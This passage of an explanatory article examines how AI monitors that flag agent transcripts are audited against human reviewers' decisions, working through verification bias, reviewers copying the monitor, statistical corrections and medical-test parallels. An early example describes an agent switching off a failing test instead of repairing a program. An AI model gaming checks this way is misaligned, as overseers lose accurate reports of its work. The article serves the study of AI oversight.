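# Using the same human reviewers to judge AI outputs and to audit the AI monitor

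## How human decisions become a monitor's answer key

An AI monitor is an AI model that grades or flags the outputs or actions of another AI model. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already run monitors on AI systems during training, evaluation or everyday use. When the model judges the quality of an answer or a piece of code, people more often call it an "AI grader" or an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model). In both cases, one model checks another because people cannot read everything.

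A reviewer is a person who decides whether an AI output, or a case flagged by the monitor, is acceptable. Teams often reuse reviewers' decisions on flagged cases to improve the monitor and to measure how well it works. These decisions then serve as an answer key, also known as ground truth or gold labels, which is the set of labels a team treats as correct when it tunes or tests the monitor. An audit compares the monitor with this key to establish how often the monitor is right and what it misses. But the reviewers who supply the key may have based their judgment of a case on the monitor's output, or the monitor may have been trained on their earlier judgments.

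### From a transcript to a decision

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, to repair a faulty program. The agent leaves a transcript, which records each action and its result. The monitor scores the transcript for how suspicious it looks, and a transcript that scores at or above a preset threshold goes to a reviewer. The reviewer might find that the agent switched off a failing test instead of repairing the program, rule this unacceptable, and decide what to do about it. A reviewer's ruling on a single case is called an adjudication.

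*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes AI companies reviewing their internal agents' work in roughly this way. "Offline" means that the review happens after the agent has acted. In some pipelines, GovAI adds, further filters between the monitor and the reviewer can discard a transcript that the monitor rightly flagged. For this reason, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that an outside evaluator should check: how much activity the monitor covers, how accurately it flags, and whether its flags reach a suitable reviewer in time. A pipeline can fail on the first and third even if its monitor flags very accurately.

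### Measuring the monitor

Accuracy needs more than one number. Take 10,000 transcripts, of which 200 are truly bad, and imagine for the moment that someone knows which.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Truly acceptable | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 434 | 9,566 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly bad cases that the monitor flags, here 140 of 200, or 70%. Specificity is the share of truly acceptable cases that it does not flag, here 9,506 of 9,800, or 97%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 140 of 434, or 32%, so a reviewer checking the flags would dismiss about two in three.

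Precision is low because bad transcripts are rare. The monitor flags only 3% of acceptable transcripts, but there are so many of them that these false alarms outnumber the 70% of bad transcripts it catches. If 2,000 of the 10,000 transcripts were bad, the same monitor with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 1,400 bad ones and 240 acceptable ones, and its precision would be 85%. A precision figure therefore applies only to the batch of cases on which it was measured. False alarms are also common in tests of existing monitors for AI agents. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that between 39% and 58% of alarms concerned safe behaviour, across four combinations of monitor and dataset. They attribute this to designers who would rather flag a borderline case than miss a bad one.

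Raw agreement is a poor guide when bad cases are rare. The monitor above agrees with the truth on 9,646 transcripts, or 96.5%. A monitor that never flagged anything would agree on 9,800, or 98%, and would be useless. Chance-corrected agreement deals with this by taking off the agreement that two unconnected labellers would reach anyway, given how often each of them answers "bad". The usual version is Cohen's kappa:

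κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the monitor labels 4.34% of transcripts "bad" and 2% are actually bad, so chance agreement is 0.0434 × 0.02 + 0.9566 × 0.98, or about 0.938. Kappa is (0.965 − 0.938) / (1 − 0.938), or about 0.43, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. The monitor that never flags anything scores exactly 0. Kappa measures agreement with the answer key whether or not the key is correct, so a mistake shared by the monitor and the key raises it.

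Lowering the threshold sends more cases to reviewers and catches more bad ones, but it also raises more false alarms. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) examines this tradeoff for edits that users propose on a question-and-answer site for programmers. The score there is the predicted probability that a reviewer will reject the edit, and recall is the share of rejected edits that the threshold catches, so "bad" means that a reviewer rejected the edit. Real teams nearly always have to use human decisions in this way to fill in the rows of the table above, because they aren't given the correct answers.

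### Four uses of one decision

The reviewer ruled against the agent for a practical reason, perhaps to have the change undone or the agent stopped. Acting on the case is the first use of the decision, and the only one that required the reviewer to make it.

The same ruling can then become an example or training label for the monitor. Many teams do this by rewriting the monitor's prompt (its written instructions) without changing the underlying model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the process: run the judge on cases that experts have labelled, measure the agreement, study the mismatches, revise the prompt, and repeat. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), about fifty such revisions raised kappa between a judge and its human reviewers from 0.37 to 0.55. Kappa for the same prompt could vary by about 0.13 between runs, so part of any single gain may be noise. Such tuning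 aims to make the judge imitate the expert. *TAG* (2026), which describes a system for generating documents and other work products, states that the judge should reproduce the expert's pattern of acceptance and rejection as well as score well on accuracy. A judge that succeeds at this will also reproduce the expert's errors.

Stored decisions also help to set the threshold. Once reviewers have judged a batch of scored transcripts, the team can count how many objectionable and how many acceptable ones each possible threshold would have flagged. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) treats the threshold, the spread of scores and how many cases reviewers can handle as a single problem, and assumes for simplicity that reviewers are always right. If reviewers make mistakes, the team also fits the threshold to those mistakes.

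Finally, the human decision can be a test label in an audit. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compares AI scanners with human grades on a random sample of transcripts, reweights the results to account for how the sample was drawn, and computes performance "assuming human labels as correct". Under that assumption, a scanner's correct answer is counted as an error whenever the human grader got it wrong.

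One system at Meta uses its workflow's decisions in all four ways. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that helps decide which code changes written by an AI agent go to human reviewers. A change counts as a pass if people merge it into the codebase and a fail if they abandon it. The system rewrites the judge's prompt to match these outcomes, picks the threshold on the same training cases, and tests the result on held-back cases. On 17 held-back changes, the judge's agreement with the outcomes beyond chance, measured by Scott's pi (a close relative of kappa), rose from 0.16 to 0.51. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the gain runs from zero to 0.74.

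The Meta labels also show how much a decision to act can differ from a judgement of quality. Most of the abandoned changes were drafts that never reached code review, and the team operating the agent had discarded many of them itself. Of the 57 changes that people abandoned after review and whose comments gave a reason, 27 had a comment citing a problem visible in the code. The others were duplicates, had been replaced by newer work, or had been closed as stale by a clean-up program. A judge trained to treat every abandoned change as a failure would learn the habits of the workflow. Shahidi and colleagues remove some of this noise by using a second AI model to filter out labels that the code cannot explain before training.

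### Why teams combine the roles

People who can tell a bad transcript from a good one are scarce. *TAG* describes expert review as the bottleneck its system is meant to remove, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people at the largest AI companies look at less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. Making labels specially for a test takes these same people away from the review queue. Shahidi and colleagues point out that such labels also go out of date whenever the agent, the model or the kind of work changes.

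Human reviewers can label outputs blind. For *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate software through its screens, human experts labelled 3,487 steps without seeing the automatic labels or which model had produced each step. The study then used these blind labels as the reference for scoring the automatic ones. But blind labelling of a random sample is slow when failures are rare. In the 10,000-transcript example, a labeller would have to read about 7,000 random transcripts to find 140 bad ones. The review queue already contains 140 bad transcripts among its 434, all with human decisions attached, so a team could understandably choose to use those decisions and avoid extra labelling.

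### Three conflicts

People often group objections to using the same reviewers to judge AI outputs and audit the monitor under "circularity" or "lack of independence", but these objections concern different faults and need different fixes.

The answer key depends on the monitor, which creates a statistical conflict even if reviewers never make mistakes. In the example, reviewers see the 434 transcripts the monitor flagged but not the 60 bad ones it missed. A key built from that queue contains no misses, so an audit against it can give badly distorted results. Yan and colleagues face a related problem when they try to find false alarms using transcripts known to be safe. Those are transcripts the monitor let through, whereas false alarms are safe transcripts it stopped, so a program trained on the first group may simply learn to reproduce the monitor's existing classifications. Tuning the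 monitor on reviewers' decisions adds to the conflict, because the monitor learns to reproduce the same decisions that will later be used to test it.

The psychological conflict is that the monitor's verdict or an earlier decision can sway the reviewer's judgement. Anchoring is the pull of a first value or suggestion on a later judgement. Automation bias is the more specific habit of accepting a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how large the effect might be. Reviewers at Anoki, an advertising company, checked AI-generated product videos scene by scene, with an AI judge's findings on the screen. One reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes. Two weeks later, with the findings hidden, the same reviewer marked it as wrong in 19% of those scenes.

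That gap means that a reviewer's agreement with a flag is weak evidence that the flag was right, though it does not show which set of marks was better. The judge's findings may have included real defects that people miss without help, and this reviewer marked fewer and fewer scenes as the session without findings went on. Reviewers at Anoki accepted 75% of the judge's product findings, but its precision was 46% on a separate set of blind labels. The videos in the first set probably had more defects, which would explain some of the difference. Agarwaal and colleagues had no blind labels for that set, so they could not tell how much was over-trust. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that feeding labels back into the judge compounds its errors when reviewers form their opinions only after seeing the judge's findings.

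Reviewers whose rulings tuned the monitor have a conflict of interest when they audit it, because they are grading a product of their own work. To report that the monitor is wrong, they may have to admit that an old ruling was wrong. Accountants call this self-review. A team that built or runs the monitor also has a stake in a good result, whoever supplied the labels. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which lists conditions for effective human oversight of AI, separates this conflict from the psychological problem of being swayed by the machine's verdict. To reduce that influence, reviewers record a judgement before they see the verdict. For organisational independence, the conditions include reviewers from outside the team that builds or operates the models, with reporting lines and a register of conflicts as evidence. One measure can't replace the other, because hiding the verdict doesn't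 change whom reviewers report to, and outside reviewers can still be swayed if they see the verdict first.

### What "the same reviewers" can mean

Using the same reviewers for both jobs can mean at least three things. In the narrowest case, a team tunes the monitor on a set of human decisions and then tests it on the same set. This can mislead even if no reviewer is biased. Agarwaal and colleagues used the same 120 blind-labelled scenes to choose the design of their product judge and to measure it, and they warn that the resulting figures are optimistic. Holding some cases back for testing, as Shahidi and colleagues did, removes this problem. They also checked whether the old judge's verdicts could have influenced the outcomes in their evaluation set, and found that 36 of the set's 43 changes dated from before those verdicts entered the workflow. The improvement held on those 36. However,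 their test labels came from the same workflow as their training labels, and they leave an independent audit of the test labels to future work.

"The same human reviewers" can also mean the same people giving new labels, which makes scores easier to compare over time. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), three reviewers scored recordings of interviews for a firm that was tracking its AI agent over several months. One of them scored every batch, so changes in the agent could be measured using her scores alone, and the recordings that she and a second reviewer both scored showed how strict he was compared with her. If a stricter reviewer had simply replaced her, the agent would have seemed to get worse. But one person's standards can also change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that developers revised their criteria as they graded outputs, because they learned what they cared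 about by grading. A reviewer's new label may therefore contradict an old one for reasons unrelated to the monitor.

In the widest sense of "the same reviewers", new people label new cases but work for the same team or employer. They have no past rulings to defend, but they probably share their colleagues' guidelines and have a manager who would like the monitor to pass. Charnock and colleagues propose bringing in independent evaluators with the same access as an employee, which would weaken the tie to the employer. But if those evaluators use the stored decisions from the review queue as their answer key, they will overlook the 60 missed transcripts, just as the company did.

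## What the arithmetic says about auditing a monitor against its own reviewers

In the 10,000-transcript example, the monitor catches 140 of the 200 bad transcripts and wrongly flags 294 acceptable ones. An accurate audit would therefore report 70% sensitivity, 97% specificity and 32% precision. The next three audits test this monitor on the same transcripts and differ only in how reviewers produce the answer key.

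### Reviewing only what the monitor flagged

In the cheapest audit, reviewers decide the 434 flagged transcripts and the team counts all the others as acceptable. Suppose the reviewers never make a mistake. They find 140 bad transcripts, and the key contains no others:

Sensitivity = 140 / 140 = 100%

Specificity = 9,566 / (9,566 + 294) = 97%

Precision = 140 / 434 = 32%

Precision is correct, and specificity is very nearly correct. Sensitivity is always 100%, because the key can mark a transcript as bad only if the monitor flagged it. A monitor that caught only one bad transcript out of 200 would also score 100%. If the unreviewed transcripts are left out of the calculation, sensitivity is still 100% and specificity drops to zero, because the monitor flagged every acceptable transcript left in the key.

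Medical statisticians call this partial verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) explains that it arises when patients who test positive on a new test are more likely to get the reference standard, the best available method for telling whether they have the disease. If researchers then drop the unverified patients, they overestimate the new test's sensitivity and underestimate its specificity.

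### Blind reviewers who make mistakes

Now suppose reviewers label all 10,000 transcripts without seeing the monitor's verdicts. They recognise 80% of the bad transcripts and wrongly label 1% of the acceptable ones as bad. Their mistakes are independent of the monitor's, so both rates are the same whether or not the monitor flagged the transcript.

The reviewers mark 160 of the 200 bad transcripts and 98 of the 9,800 acceptable ones as bad, so the key lists 258 as bad. The monitor flagged 112 of the 160 (70%) and about 3 of the 98 (3%).

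| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers say bad | 115 | 143 | 258 |
| Reviewers say acceptable | 319 | 9,423 | 9,742 |
| Total | 434 | 9,566 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity appears to be 115/258, or 45%, and precision 115/434, or 26%. The monitor looks worse than it is on both counts.

Measured sensitivity falls entirely because reviewers wrongly marked 98 acceptable transcripts as bad. The monitor correctly let 95 of them through, but the audit counts those as misses. The 40 bad transcripts that reviewers missed don't change sensitivity, because the monitor flagged 70% of them, the same rate as for the other bad transcripts. They do lower measured precision, because 28 correct flags now count as false alarms. A 1% error rate on acceptable transcripts lowers sensitivity this much because they outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1. *Challenges in the real world use of classification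 accuracy metrics* gives a similar example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. Reference labels that miss 10 positives and add 90 false ones cut a classifier's apparent recall from 80% to 50%.

### Reviewers who copy the monitor half the time

In the last audit, the same reviewers can see the monitor's verdict. They adopt it half the time and otherwise judge exactly as they did when blind.

Of the 434 flagged transcripts, the reviewers mark 217 as bad by copying the monitor. They judge the other 217 for themselves and mark about 57 as bad, the same proportion as in the blind audit, which brings the total to 274. Copying never leads them to mark an unflagged transcript as bad, so the number of unflagged transcripts marked bad falls by half, from 143 in the blind audit to 72. The key now lists 346 transcripts as bad, and the monitor flagged 274 of them. Its sensitivity appears to be 79%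 and its precision 63%.

| | True value | Only flagged cases reviewed | All reviewed blind | Half the verdicts copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts counted as bad | 200 | 140 | 258 | 346 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 100% | 45% | 79% |
| Specificity | 97% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Precision | 32% | 32% | 26% | 63% |

Reviewers who copy the monitor produce a worse answer key than blind reviewers, mislabeling 246 transcripts instead of 138. Yet the monitor's apparent sensitivity rises by 34 percentage points, because most of the mistakes in the copied key are also the monitor's mistakes. Stahlmann and colleagues call the medical version of this problem incorporation bias, and they say that expert panels deciding who has the disease must not know the result of the test under study.

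Two tests can have correlated errors without anyone copying, and this correlation also raises the apparent sensitivity of the test being evaluated. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which researchers compare a new test with an imperfect one. The new test's apparent sensitivity is 51% if the errors are independent, 67% if their correlation is 0.4, and 79% if it is 0.7.

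### Correcting for known reviewer error

If a team knows how often its reviewers err, it can try to undo the damage. The method extends a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let N be the number of transcripts, B the unknown number that are truly bad and K the number that reviewers condemn. Let s be the share of bad transcripts that reviewers catch (0.80) and f the share of acceptable ones that they wrongly condemn (0.01). Then

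K = sB + f(N − B)

and therefore

B = (K − fN) / (s − f)

In the blind audit, this formula gives (258 − 100) / 0.79 = 200 bad transcripts, which is correct. The team then applies the same formula to the flagged transcripts alone. Reviewers marked 114.94 of those 434 as bad (before rounding), so the number that are truly bad is (114.94 − 4.34) / 0.79 = 140. Dividing 140 by 200 gives the monitor's true sensitivity, 70%.

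Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives this two-by-two correction step by step. Sherwin assumes that the reference standard and the new test misclassify patients independently, and considers that reasonable if, for example, they work by different mechanisms. The mechanisms may not be different when a human and an AI model read the same transcript.

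The correction also depends heavily on f, the rate at which blind reviewers wrongly condemn acceptable transcripts. The reviewers' 80% catch rate cancels out when the team divides one estimate by the other, but the 1% value of f does not. If the team believed f was 0.5%, the corrected sensitivity would be 54%. If it believed f was 1.5%, the corrected sensitivity would be 100%. Few teams could measure a rate like this to within half a percentage point.

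### A sensitivity of 110%

Applied to the copying reviewers, with the same s and f, the formula gives

All transcripts: (346 − 100) / 0.79 = 311 bad

Flagged transcripts: (274.47 − 4.34) / 0.79 = 342 bad

Corrected sensitivity = 342 / 311 = 110%

The formula estimates about minus 31 bad transcripts in the unflagged pile, so it puts more bad transcripts among the flagged ones than there are in total, which is impossible. Reviewers who wrongly mark 1% of acceptable transcripts as bad should mark about 96 of the 9,566 unflagged ones as bad even if all of them are acceptable. These reviewers marked only 72, because half the time they took the absence of a flag to mean the transcript was acceptable. The impossible estimate shows that the assumed 1% error rate does not describe how they judge unflagged transcripts.

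The correction can also give impossible answers on real medical data. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, applied it to two fluorescence devices that detect tooth decay, with visual inspection as the reference standard, and obtained sensitivities of 104% and 109%. They warn against concluding from such a figure that the errors are correlated, because their simulations also produced impossible values with independent errors when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease.

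Only 2% of the transcripts in the example are bad, so chance matters here as well. If blind reviewers labelled a random 1,000 transcripts instead of all 10,000, roughly one audit in ten would return an impossible sensitivity by chance. With all 10,000 labelled, chance is a very unlikely explanation for such a result, and the team should suspect either copying or a wrong figure for f.

There may still be copying even when the audit gives a possible answer. The next table shows the audit repeated with different amounts of copying. The monitor's true sensitivity is 70% and its true precision is 32% throughout.

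| Share of verdicts copied | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent precision | "Corrected" sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 26% | 70% |
| One in ten | 53% | 34% | 81% |
| One in five | 61% | 41% | 90% |
| One in three | 70% | 51% | 100% |
| One in two | 79% | 63% | 110% |

If reviewers copy one verdict in five, the corrected sensitivity is a believable 90%, which is 20 points too high. If they copy one in three, the uncorrected sensitivity happens to be right and the correction introduces an error. The size of the error therefore depends on how often real reviewers copy, which only experiments can measure.

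Blinding stops reviewers from copying the monitor, but it does not guarantee independent errors, because some transcripts are hard for everyone. Suppose 100 of the 200 bad transcripts are obvious, and both the monitor and the blind reviewers catch them all. Of the 100 subtle ones, the monitor catches 40 and the reviewers catch 60. The overall rates are still 70% for the monitor and 80% for the reviewers. But because both catch every obvious case, they agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the monitor's corrected sensitivity comes out at 78%.

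A team can repair the correction by measuring the reviewers' error rates separately for flagged and unflagged transcripts. The copying reviewers catch 90% of the bad transcripts that are flagged and wrongly mark 50.5% of the acceptable flagged ones as bad. For unflagged transcripts, the rates are 40% and 0.5%. With these four rates, the formula gives the correct counts of 140 bad transcripts among the flagged and 60 among the unflagged. But to measure the rates, the team needs to show reviewers transcripts with the monitor's verdict attached, and it must know the true status of those transcripts from some other source.

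### Estimating what the unreviewed cases contain

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method in 1983 that can correct the audit that reviewed only flagged cases, provided someone also reviews at least some of the unflagged ones. The analyst calculates the share of reviewed cases that were bad, separately for flagged and unflagged cases, and applies each share to the unreviewed cases in the same group. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to patients who have had three screening tests, so it would suit a team running several monitors at once.

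*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical cancer-screening example to which the method applies. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%.

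The Begg-Greenes calculation applies the disease rates among biopsied patients to everyone who was scanned. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had the disease, which implies about 67 cases among all 100 patients with such scans. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had it, which implies 50 cases among all 400. Sensitivity is then 67/117, or 57%, so the scan misses more than two in five cancers, although it had seemed to catch nearly all of them. Specificity is 350/383, or 91%.

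The method assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are no more likely to have the disease than those who did not. A doctor would break that assumption by ordering biopsies for the patients with normal scans who look most unwell. A team would break it too if its staff sent unflagged transcripts for review because they seemed suspicious. Selecting the unflagged transcripts at random avoids the problem.

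Even a random sample can contain too few misses to estimate sensitivity reliably. If reviewers check all 434 flagged transcripts and a random 500 of the others, they should expect to find about three bad ones among the 500. Finding three would give an estimate of 57 misses among all the unflagged transcripts and a sensitivity of 71%. Finding one would give 88%, and finding none would give 100% again. The full title of the study with the cancer example calls such corrections inadequate "when there are few false negatives".

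The method also does not correct the reviewers' own mistakes. A Begg-Greenes audit would give a sensitivity of about 45% on average with the blind reviewers described earlier, and about 79% with reviewers who copy half the time.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

A different family of methods does without the key altogether. A latent-class model treats the true status of each case as unknown, and estimates it together with the error rates of everyone who labelled the case. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, set out the basic version. For three labellers with sensitivities S₁, S₂ and S₃, specificities C₁, C₂ and C₃, and a share π of truly bad cases, the probability that all three say "bad" is

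π S₁S₂S₃ + (1 − π)(1 − C₁)(1 − C₂)(1 − C₃)

The first term covers bad cases that all three catch, and the second covers acceptable cases that all three wrongly flag. Every other pattern of answers has a similar formula. Fitting the model means finding the error rates that best reproduce how often each pattern occurs.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a widely used procedure for this in 1979. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each labeller disagrees with those answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to labellers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing.

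Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that even two tests can be enough to estimate the tests' error rates, if researchers use both on two populations with different rates of disease. Each population yields a two-by-two table with three independent numbers, which gives six numbers for six unknowns: two rates of disease, two sensitivities and two specificities. The method requires each test's error rates to be the same in both populations.

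In their basic form, all of these models assume that the labellers' errors are independent once the true status is fixed, and the multiplication in the formula depends on this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) notes that later work added features such as item difficulty and labeller skill but typically kept the assumption. Under this assumption, two labellers can agree more often than chance only because both track the truth. If a reviewer agrees with the monitor because they copied it, the model treats the agreement as evidence that both are accurate.

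In the running example, suppose the reviewers who copy half the time also label a second batch of 10,000 transcripts, of which 2,000 are bad. From the two batches, the Hui-Walter method estimates the monitor's sensitivity at 84% and its specificity at 98.6%, when the true values are 70% and 97%. It also estimates that the first batch contains about 360 bad transcripts instead of 200. Every estimate is a possible value, and the model reproduces both tables exactly, so nothing in the data would alert the team. The two tables supply only six independent numbers and the model already has six unknowns, so it can't also estimate how often the reviewers copy.

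Reviewers can overlap in less obvious ways than copying. They may have trained together, follow the same guidelines or have discussed the same difficult cases. Replacing some of them with AI models introduces an overlap of its own. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges, built from five openly available models with two prompts each, choose the better of two answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is roughly

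n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which comes to about 3.5 for these ten. Better judges were not more independent. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent errors would produce.

Some newer methods model the dependence between labels. The Ising-model paper estimates how strongly pairs of judges influence or resemble one another. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) deals with repeated ratings from a single judge, which are not independent either. *JABER* (2026) jointly estimates whether an existing label is correct and whether the people and models behind the labels share a persistent bias. These methods suit teams that have many labels for each case, but a monitor and one reviewer supply only two.

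### Using human labels to correct AI judges

In most recent work on AI judges, people label a small sample of cases as an answer key. The analyst estimates the judge's error rates from this sample, then uses them to correct the judge's scores on a much larger set.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had fourteen language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and then judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, and labelling five of those six took about 200 hours. The judges accepted valid comments more than 96% of the time, but most of them rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call these the true-positive and true-negative rates. As monitors looking for bad comments, the judges would have high specificity and very low sensitivity.

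Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge with these rates would still be right about 91% of the time. Voting gave a limited improvement because about a quarter of the invalid comments got past all fourteen judges.

The correction in *Beyond Consensus* is a regression. If a model's comments are valid with probability g, and a judge has a true-positive rate of v⁺ and a true-negative rate of v⁻, the judge should accept a share of the comments equal to

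g v⁺ + (1 − g)(1 − v⁻)

Fourteen models and fourteen judges give 196 such shares, from which the regression estimates 42 unknowns. Without human labels, its largest error in estimating a model's share of valid comments was 15.8 percentage points, because it tended to converge on estimates that reflected the judges' shared leniency. With human labels for one model's comments, it matched the best voting rule, and with labels for five models, its largest error fell to 1.2 points. The number of AI opinions was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the human labels.

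The 1.2 points measure distance from the human labels, so any mistakes in those labels carry over to the method. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same whichever model wrote the comment, though Jain and colleagues acknowledge that these rates may vary in practice.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the Rogan-Gladen formula directly to correct the share of answers that a judge accepts. They add a confidence interval that allows for error in both the test sample and the human-labelled sample. They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. For six models, their 95% intervals contained the win rate from human votes in 95% to 99% of trials.

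Lee and colleagues treat human evaluation as the truth, so their formula can't correct for reviewers who copied the monitor. Suppose a team uses the key from the copying audit to measure the monitor's error rates, and then estimates how many transcripts are bad. The formula returns 346, the number the reviewers labeled bad, when the true number is 200. *Prediction-powered inference*, a popular alternative, adds the average gap between human and AI labels to the AI's score. It has the same limitation because copying shrinks that gap.

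*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to people who make mistakes. If the human error rates are known, and human and judge errors are independent given the true label, the analyst can recover the judge's error rates. If the human error rates are unknown, one human label per output is generally not enough to determine how accurate the outputs are. Repeated labels or expert rulings could supply the missing information.

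Their experiments also show that raw accuracy is a poor measure of a judge. On multiple-choice questions with known answers, Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of the answers by hand. GPT-5.5 was usually right, so a judge could score well by accepting most of its answers. Only six of the 56 pairings of a judge with another model saved any human labels.

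Error rates measured on one model may not hold for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell right from wrong and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Fiedler found a case in which using one set of error rates for two models made the better model appear, with high confidence, to be the worse one. A team that takes its monitor's error rates from last year's agent and applies them to a new agent runs the same risk. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses this by letting the judge's error rates differ between groups of outputs.

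### What high agreement can establish

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a test for deciding whether an AI model can replace a human annotator. The test measures agreement with other annotators rather than correctness. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. The analyst leaves one person out and checks, example by example, whether the AI or that person agrees better with the others. The analyst repeats this for each person and tests whether the AI did at least nearly as well as the person, with an allowance for the higher cost of human work. The AI passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the annotators. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six AI models tested passed.

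The test assumes that true labels are unavailable and uses the annotators' collective answers to approximate them. It can therefore show that a model is as good a member of the group as another person would be. It can't detect a mistake that the whole group makes, and it needs annotators who have not seen the model's answers. In the running example, the monitor agrees with a blind reviewer on 95.4% of transcripts, and two blind reviewers agree with each other on 97.4%, so the monitor seems less typical of the group than the reviewers. If each reviewer copies the monitor's answer half the time, the monitor agrees with a reviewer on 97.7% of transcripts, and two reviewers agree with each other on only 97.0%. The monitor now seems more typical than the reviewers, although it has not changed.

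Failures are also rare enough that a random sample of 100 transcripts would contain only about two. With an allowance of 0.1, a monitor that never flagged anything would pass the test, because it would tie with the excluded reviewer on nearly every transcript. Calderon and colleagues describe a modified version of the test for data in which one label is much more common than the other.

When a monitor and a reviewer disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, but both may be wrong when they agree. The monitor and the blind reviewers share about 15 mistakes across the 10,000 transcripts, whereas the monitor and the copying reviewers share about 185. An expert who rechecked only the disagreements would miss all of these shared mistakes.

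High agreement does limit the monitor's total errors if the team knows from another source that reviewers seldom err. The monitor can't make more errors than the number of disagreements plus reviewer errors, even if the monitor's and reviewers' errors are correlated. For the blind audit, that limit is 462 + 138, or 600 transcripts. But a monitor that flagged 434 transcripts could miss 183 of the 200 bad ones and still be within that limit.

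Agreement can be a good measure if the team only wants to predict what its reviewers would decide. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth, makes the same distinction. Experts' markings on an X-ray are an adequate answer key for a program whose stated task is to find dark areas on that X-ray, but not for one claimed to detect the disease, which may not show on the image. Similarly, if an agent did something harmful that left no trace in its transcript, the monitor and a blind reviewer would both pass it, and the audit would count the monitor's decision as correct.

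## Evidence from medical tests and fingerprint comparison

Medical researchers evaluate a new test by comparing it with a reference standard. The test corresponds to the monitor and the reference standard to the answer key. Many diseases have no definitive laboratory test, so doctors decide who is ill, and they may already have seen the new test's result. Fingerprint examiners have a similar problem when they check a match that a colleague has already declared.

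### When the test helps to decide the diagnosis

Incorporation bias arises when the test under study forms part of the reference standard. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give the example of a 2008 study of children with a shunt, a tube that drains excess fluid from the brain. The researchers tested how well X-rays and CT scans reveal a shunt that has stopped working. They counted a shunt as faulty if neurosurgeons decided to operate on it, but the neurosurgeons had seen the images before deciding, so the images influenced the diagnoses used to judge the images. Pavlou and colleagues consider this standard reasonable because no independent one existed, and the researchers warned that their estimate of sensitivity might be too high.

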